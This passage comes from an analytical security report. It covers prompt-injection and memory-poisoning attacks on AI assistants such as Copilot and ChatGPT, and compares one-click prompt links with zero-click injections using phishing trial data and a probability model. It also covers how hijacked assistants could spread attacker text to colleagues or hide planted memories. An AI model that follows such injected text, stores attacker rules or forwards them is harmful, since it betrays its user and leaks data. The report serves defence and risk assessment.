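Harm from any single button is probably small. Microsoft's examples of serious damage, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical. But some of the prompts it found came from health and finance sites, where a biased answer could matter a lot. Microsoft also notes that many of these sites have comment sections, and that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may give extra weight to what strangers write there, but it reports no test of this.

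Web pages also contain hidden requests for favourable treatment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) includes a page that asked AI crawlers for a positive review of an Excel tutorial. Unless the assistant writes to memory, such text can only affect answers based on that page. The paper also includes messages from site owners who only wanted AI systems to go away, so hidden instructions alone aren't evidence of an attempt to deceive users.

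Vendors can act without settling the question. An assistant that stores text from a recipe site's link can also store text from a criminal's link, and the same fix addresses both.

### Telling the user, or asking first

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows a "Memory updated" notice after it saves something. Embrace The Red describes the notice as small text below the user's prompt, and the only clue that Copilot had written to its memory. The notice helps only if the user then opens the settings to see what changed. Copilot also shows it for memories the user wanted, which gives people reason to stop reading it. The notice would be much more useful if it displayed the saved sentence, its source and an undo button.

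Embrace The Red proposes that an assistant save memories automatically only when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest a memory for the user to accept. Under this rule, the planted web page, the shared file and the Einstein biography would each have produced a suggestion unrelated to the user's request. Users approve too many things by reflex, but someone who had asked for a summary would find it fairly easy to refuse a suggestion to remember unfamiliar rules.

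The rule wouldn't stop the summary buttons, because their instruction arrives in the user's own message and explicitly asks the assistant to remember something. Microsoft has stated that Copilot saves information only when there is "a clear intent to remember", but a prompt link can supply that intent. To prevent this, a vendor would have to treat any message that came from a link as someone else's words and ask the user before storing anything from it.

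### Reviewing what the assistant remembers

Most assistants have a settings page where users can read and delete memories, and Microsoft recommends checking it regularly. Checking should work well against ZombieAgent's rules, since few people would believe they had asked the assistant to read a certain email before every answer. It works less well against advertising, because an entry that names a financial blog as a good source looks like something the user might once have said.

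According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may leave out details, and the sources that can appear under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. ChatGPT's older form of memory kept a list of separate entries, but the newer form keeps updating a broad summary, so a planted sentence may no longer have its own entry to delete.

Deleting a planted memory also takes more than one step. ChatGPT users have to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from, because ChatGPT may also draw on past chats. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft describes one step for deleting saved memories and another for deleting what Copilot has inferred from chat history. A victim who deletes only the planted memory could leave a copy of the attacker's text in the chat history.

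Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This is worth trying against a crude advertisement, but the model still has the planted text in its input when it answers. Varonis notes that poisoned memory could make Copilot withhold information, and an attacker could use that to hide the memory itself.

### Expiry and records of changes

Memories could expire after a few months unless the user confirmed them. This would limit the damage from planted memories that nobody notices, which is probably most of them. Users would have to renew the preferences they wanted to keep, but a vendor could reduce the number of renewals by applying expiry only to memories written while the assistant was handling a link, a file or a web page. An attacker whose rule ran before every answer could also try to have the assistant save it again.

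When Microsoft described its controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot in the spring of 2026, companies could not impose such a limit. If an administrator set a rule to delete Copilot chats after three months, the memories remained. Memory was on by default, and administrators could turn it off but not restrict what went into it.

Changes to memory also produced no entries in Microsoft's audit log. Embrace The Red argues that enabling the feature by default without audit logs is indefensible, since untrusted content can change how the assistant behaves. The missing logs are especially a problem because the researcher could make Copilot delete memories as well as add them, so an attacker could have removed the evidence.

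Administrators had a partial substitute, because they could search and delete employees' saved memories. A company that found the same sentence about one supplier in forty employees' memories would have good reason to suspect a button or an email campaign. But such a search finds only memories that still exist. In August 2026, Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM569612* (2026) announced that companies would be able to keep earlier versions of memories for investigations, with release planned for September.

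Microsoft also published searches that companies can run in its security products to find emails, Teams messages and clicks involving assistant links with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The searches cover the past week by default and can go back up to 30 days. A match shows that someone received or clicked such a link, but not that the assistant stored anything. An attacker can evade the searches by avoiding those words, although the companies in the study had no reason to.

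People with personal accounts have no administrator to run these searches. In ChatGPT, they can open an unfamiliar file or page in a temporary chat, which OpenAI says never creates or updates memories. The user has to choose a temporary chat before the conversation starts, and can't do so when a summary button opens an ordinary chat.

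## How often people click, and how much a required click lowers the risk

Precautions such as using a temporary chat depend on people stopping to think before they open a link. Phishing trials give the best evidence of how often they do. Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get someone to open a link or give up a password, and many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who clicks.

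### What phishing trials found

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The 19,789 employees each received about one email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The health system randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to none. The study counted a click on the link as a failure, and a one-click attack also needs only a click.

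The click rate depended mostly on the email. 1.82% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another field study of employees, may explain why the effect was so small. It found that training worked mainly as a periodic reminder, and concluded that phishing is a problem of attention rather than knowledge.

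How often people click depends on the email. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 staff of a US financial technology firm, whose click rates rose from 7.0% for emails that were easy to recognise as phishing to 15.0% for hard ones. They found no significant effect of training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment with 7,225 undergraduates in which 13.3% clicked overall, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration.

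### Phishing written by AI

The largest trial of personalised AI phishing took place at a German university. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) entered employees' email addresses into a search engine, then had language models build a profile of each person from the results and write an email to match. They could do this for about half of the staff, because the other half had no public information online. About 10.0% of the people targeted this way clicked, compared with 3.7% for generic phishing emails written by a model and 4.1% for those written by a person. The personal details probably explain most of the difference, but the comparison is imperfect because most of the generic emails went to staff without public information.

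A human expert who spent about seven minutes on each target got an even higher click rate, 24.2%. That figure comes from 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 33%. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) reported much higher click rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, and ordinary phishing emails from 12%. But the trial had only 101 participants, split into four groups. They had signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they worked or studied, so they were expecting messages from strangers. Even the ordinary phishing emails got about three times the click rate of the generic emails at the German university.

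The university's 10.0% is the better guide to ordinary staff. A determined attacker might do better, because the university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used only modest, locally run models. But the university also let the emails through its spam filter, which would block some of the emails in a real campaign.

Older people don't fall for phishing at unusual rates in the little evidence available. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that AI-written phishing compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers.

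### When the address is genuine

The common advice to check where a link leads helps against ordinary phishing, because the attacker has to bring the victim to a site the attacker controls. But a prompt link leads to the assistant's real site, so someone who checks the domain carefully will find it correct.

Technical protections have the same gap. Taler notes that link filters don't block SearchLeak's link, because it goes to a Microsoft domain. UC San Diego's article on the trial, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, recommends two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct domain. These are sensible protections against stolen passwords, but they don't stop a prompt link, because the victim is on the correct domain and has already signed in.

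It's unclear how much a genuine address raises the click rate. At the German university, the emails and their links used outside domains, and none of these trials sent people to an assistant's real site. If most people who click never look at the address, a genuine one won't change what they do, but it would matter for those who look and would otherwise have refused. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious when the sender seemed more credible (a rank correlation of −0.44). This suggests that familiarity helps the attacker, but the study didn't measure clicks.

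The rate could also be lower, because few people expect a colleague to send them a search in Copilot and the link might seem odd. "Summarize with AI" buttons are making such links more ordinary, though. The trials don't show how many people who click would be signed in to the assistant at the time, or how often staff would report a link whose address looks fine.

### A simple model

An attack on one person has to get through three steps. The attacker's material has to arrive, something has to trigger it, and the model has to follow the injected instructions. If each probability already takes account of the steps before it, the chance of success is their product:

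q = delivery × trigger × injection success

In a one-click attack the trigger is the victim's click. In a zero-click attack on an assistant it is usually the assistant's retrieval of the material while it answers an ordinary question. If the attacker targets N people and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

As an illustration, suppose that delivery and injection always succeed, that 3% of people click, and that the assistant retrieves a planted email for 40% of people. The phishing trials make 3% plausible for a dull email, but the 40% is not based on any measurement.

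The one-click attack succeeds against one chosen person 3% of the time and the zero-click attack 40% of the time, about thirteen times as often. If the attacker targets 200 staff and needs only one victim, the one-click attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or 99.8%, and the zero-click attack is practically certain to succeed. To be 99% sure of at least one victim, the attacker needs 152 recipients for the one-click attack and 10 for the zero-click attack.

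So how much a required click helps depends on what the attacker wants. It protects a specific target, such as a finance director, quite well. It does little for a company where any employee's account would serve the attacker's purpose, for example because everyone can open the same shared documents. The expected number of victims among the 200 still differs, at about 6 in one case and 80 in the other, and this matters if the harm grows with each account. CVSS 3.1 lowers its exploitability score by the same 27% in all these situations.

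The gap for one person also depends on how good the lure is. If the attacker gets the 30.80% click rate of the vacation-policy email, the zero-click attack is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one-click attack. Prominent targets may be harder to lure, since the automated emails in the German trial worked least well on people with the most public information about them.

Some companies let an agent, instead of an employee, sort incoming mail and decide what is safe. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts human failure rates in phishing simulations at about 9–20%, but reports that email agents could fail more than 97% of the time if someone deliberately chose the worst valid configuration. If such an agent also opens links, its error rate replaces the employee's click rate in the model.

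### How often injections succeed

Injection usually fails in tests of recent models, whereas the example assumed that it always works. The results vary greatly with the model, the task and the number of attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so an attacker with different methods might do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the Sol figures describe test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

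Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had one language model write injections against another and improve them after each failure. They tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in settings such as email and banking. The best method succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5 and 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The paper also reports a 30% success rate against GPT-5 within four attempts. Four attempts at about 5% each would succeed at most about 20% of the time, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the attack.

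The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts. With Anthropic's own browser software, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a strong result but still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. VentureBeat gives figures for the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, taken from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models.

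| Model and setting | Attacker's effort | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect tests | Automated attacker, average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | Automated attacker, average per query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5, office and banking tasks | Injections refined by another model | About 5% | Hofer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
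| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | One attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | One attempt | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the choice of test can affect the success rate more than 14 extra attempts do. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in the coding test, but only 5.5% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Against Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt often worked when the model operated a screen.

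Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. Some targets evidently withstand many attempts while others fail early.

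Repeated attempts are easier to make without a click, because each new attempt with a prompt link needs another one.

### When the one-click attack is the likelier one

All these figures are for indirect injection, where the instructions are in content the model reads while doing a task for the user. Text in a prompt link arrives as the user's own message, so resistance to indirect injection doesn't help much against it.

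OpenAI's tests of direct injection, in which Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts, don't settle the matter either, because they measure whether a user can override the instructions of OpenAI or an app's developer. A prompt link usually asks for something the user is allowed to request, such as a search of their own mailbox, so it doesn't need to override those instructions. Other protections can still interfere, and Varonis had to disguise its requests to Copilot.

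The table below changes only the assumed injection success and keeps the 3% click rate and the 40% retrieval rate.

| Assumed injection success | One chosen person: one-click | One chosen person: zero-click | Anyone among 200: one-click | Anyone among 200: zero-click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for both | 3% | 40% | 99.8% | Practically 100% |
| 5% for both | 0.15% | 2% | 26% | 98% |
| 100% by link, 5% by email | 3% | 2% | 99.8% | 98% |
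| 100% by link, 0.21% by email | 3% | 0.08% | 99.8% | 15% |

If injection is equally hard through a link and through an email, requiring a click lowers the risk even for a group of 200, because neither attack is certain to find a victim any more. But if the model follows instructions from the link and mostly resists those in the email, the one-click attack is more likely to succeed, even against one person. With Astra's rate for emails, it is about 36 times as likely to succeed.

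A 100% success rate for links is probably too high, but the conclusion holds at a lower rate. At 50%, the one-click attack would still succeed against at least one of the 200 staff 95% of the time. As vendors train models to resist indirect injection, prompt links and stolen credentials will probably become relatively more attractive to attackers. Zero-click attacks still work where the flaw is in the product's own code, as in AutoJack.

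### Harm depends on access, not clicks

The model doesn't account for how much damage a successful attack would do. In the disclosed cases, the damage depended on what the assistant could read and do.

The one-click and zero-click versions of AutoJack come closest to a controlled comparison. Either way, the attacker's program would run with the developer's access.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both took company data from Microsoft's business assistant, but only SearchLeak needed a click. Reprompt also needed one click, and it reached only the information the consumer assistant had about its user.

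The most severe case was a one-click attack, in which the OpenClaw link could give an attacker control of the owner's whole computer. By contrast, the Barracuda emails that no one had to open could only change what an assistant told its user. Researchers look for impressive demonstrations, so the disclosed cases are a poor guide to how common each level of harm is, but they do show that requiring a click doesn't limit how much damage an attack can do.

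Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the damage. If a one-click attack on an agent with full control of a computer is thirteen times less likely to work than a zero-click attack on a mail summariser but does twenty times the damage, it is the bigger risk to a given person. An organisation that ranked the risk of these two assistants by whether an attack needed a click would get the order wrong.

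### Spread from one victim to the next

An assistant that can send messages could pass the attacker's text on to its user's colleagues, as in the worm-like version of ZombieAgent.

Whether such an attack grows depends on how many new victims each victim produces on average. If a hijacked assistant writes to m people, that number is m × q. Under the assumptions of the first example, with messages sent to 20 colleagues, a 3% click rate means each victim produces 0.6 new ones, so the attack dies out after about 2.5 victims, including the first. With 40% retrieval, each victim produces 8, which would lead to 512 new victims in the third round if nobody received the message twice.

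An attack that requires a click can still spread. It could send messages to everyone in a victim's address book, and with 100 recipients, a 3% click rate gives 3 new victims each time. The click rate would probably be higher than in trials with outside senders, because the message comes from a colleague. Zenity Labs' forged agent used this advantage by sending a Teams message under the victim's name.

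Requiring a click slows the attack and makes it visible. Each round has to wait until people read their messages. If 100 people receive the message, about 97 see it without clicking, and any of them might report it. A zero-click attack on agents that run every few minutes could finish several rounds before anyone looked.

A spreading text also has to work on people whose tasks the attacker doesn't know. Hofer and colleagues found that injections they optimised across many tasks at once did as well as or better than injections written for one task, and also worked on tasks and settings that the optimisation hadn't included. But injections tuned on small open models didn't work on GPT-5, so an attack might not spread to a company that uses a different assistant. Within one company, though, everyone often uses the same assistant.

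Low injection success also slows automatic spread. With 20 recipients and 40% retrieval, injection has to succeed more than 12.5% of the time for the attack to grow. At 5%, the 20 messages produce 0.4 new victims, and the attack dies out.

Requiring approval before the assistant sends a message would make the attack depend on a person again. If people approved as readily as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who approved more than 86% of dangerous commands, the number of new victims would fall only from 8 to about 7. Limiting how many people an assistant may write to without a specific request would do more, because it reduces m directly. Allowing mail only within the company wouldn't stop the spread among colleagues.

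### Where the model misleads

The formula for N people assumes that their outcomes are independent, which is least true of the injection step. Everyone in a company may use the same model behind the same filter, so a text that fails on one employee's assistant will often fail on all of them. If "5% success" means that 5% of texts work on everybody and the rest on nobody, the chance of at least one victim among 200 people is about 5% for both kinds of attack. If outcomes are independent, it is 26% for one-click attacks and 98% for zero-click attacks. The real chance is somewhere in between, and the Opus 4.5 figures suggest that attempts are partly correlated.

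If an attacker has tested a text on the same product and found that it works, as Radware did with ShadowLeak, injection succeeds close to 100% of the time, and the first row of the table applies.

Clicks are also correlated, because everyone receives the same email, but they are not heavily concentrated in a few gullible people. In the UC San Diego trial, 56% of staff clicked at least once, compared with the little over 60% expected from the measured click rates if each person's clicks were independent from one email to the next. Repeated campaigns therefore keep getting clicks from new people.

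The model also treats the 200 attempts as if they happened at once, but in practice the first report of an email gives the company a chance to remove it. Rozema and Davis found that reports came before any click in 36–55% of campaigns. At a 3% click rate, withdrawing the email after 20 people have seen it lowers the chance of at least one click from 99.8% to 46%. Withdrawing it after 100 have seen it lowers the chance only to 95%. Reporting helps much less against a zero-click attack, since the assistant may process the email before anyone sees it, and with a 40% chance of retrieval, 20 people are enough to make at least one retrieval almost certain. Reporting may also help less against prompt links than the trials imply, because employees have less reason to report an address that looks right.

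Injection success rates go out of date quickly, and they can change without a new model. Anthropic cut the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding safeguards around the model. If a vendor stops links from running the text they contain, that attack's success rate drops to zero for every customer at once, however many would have clicked.
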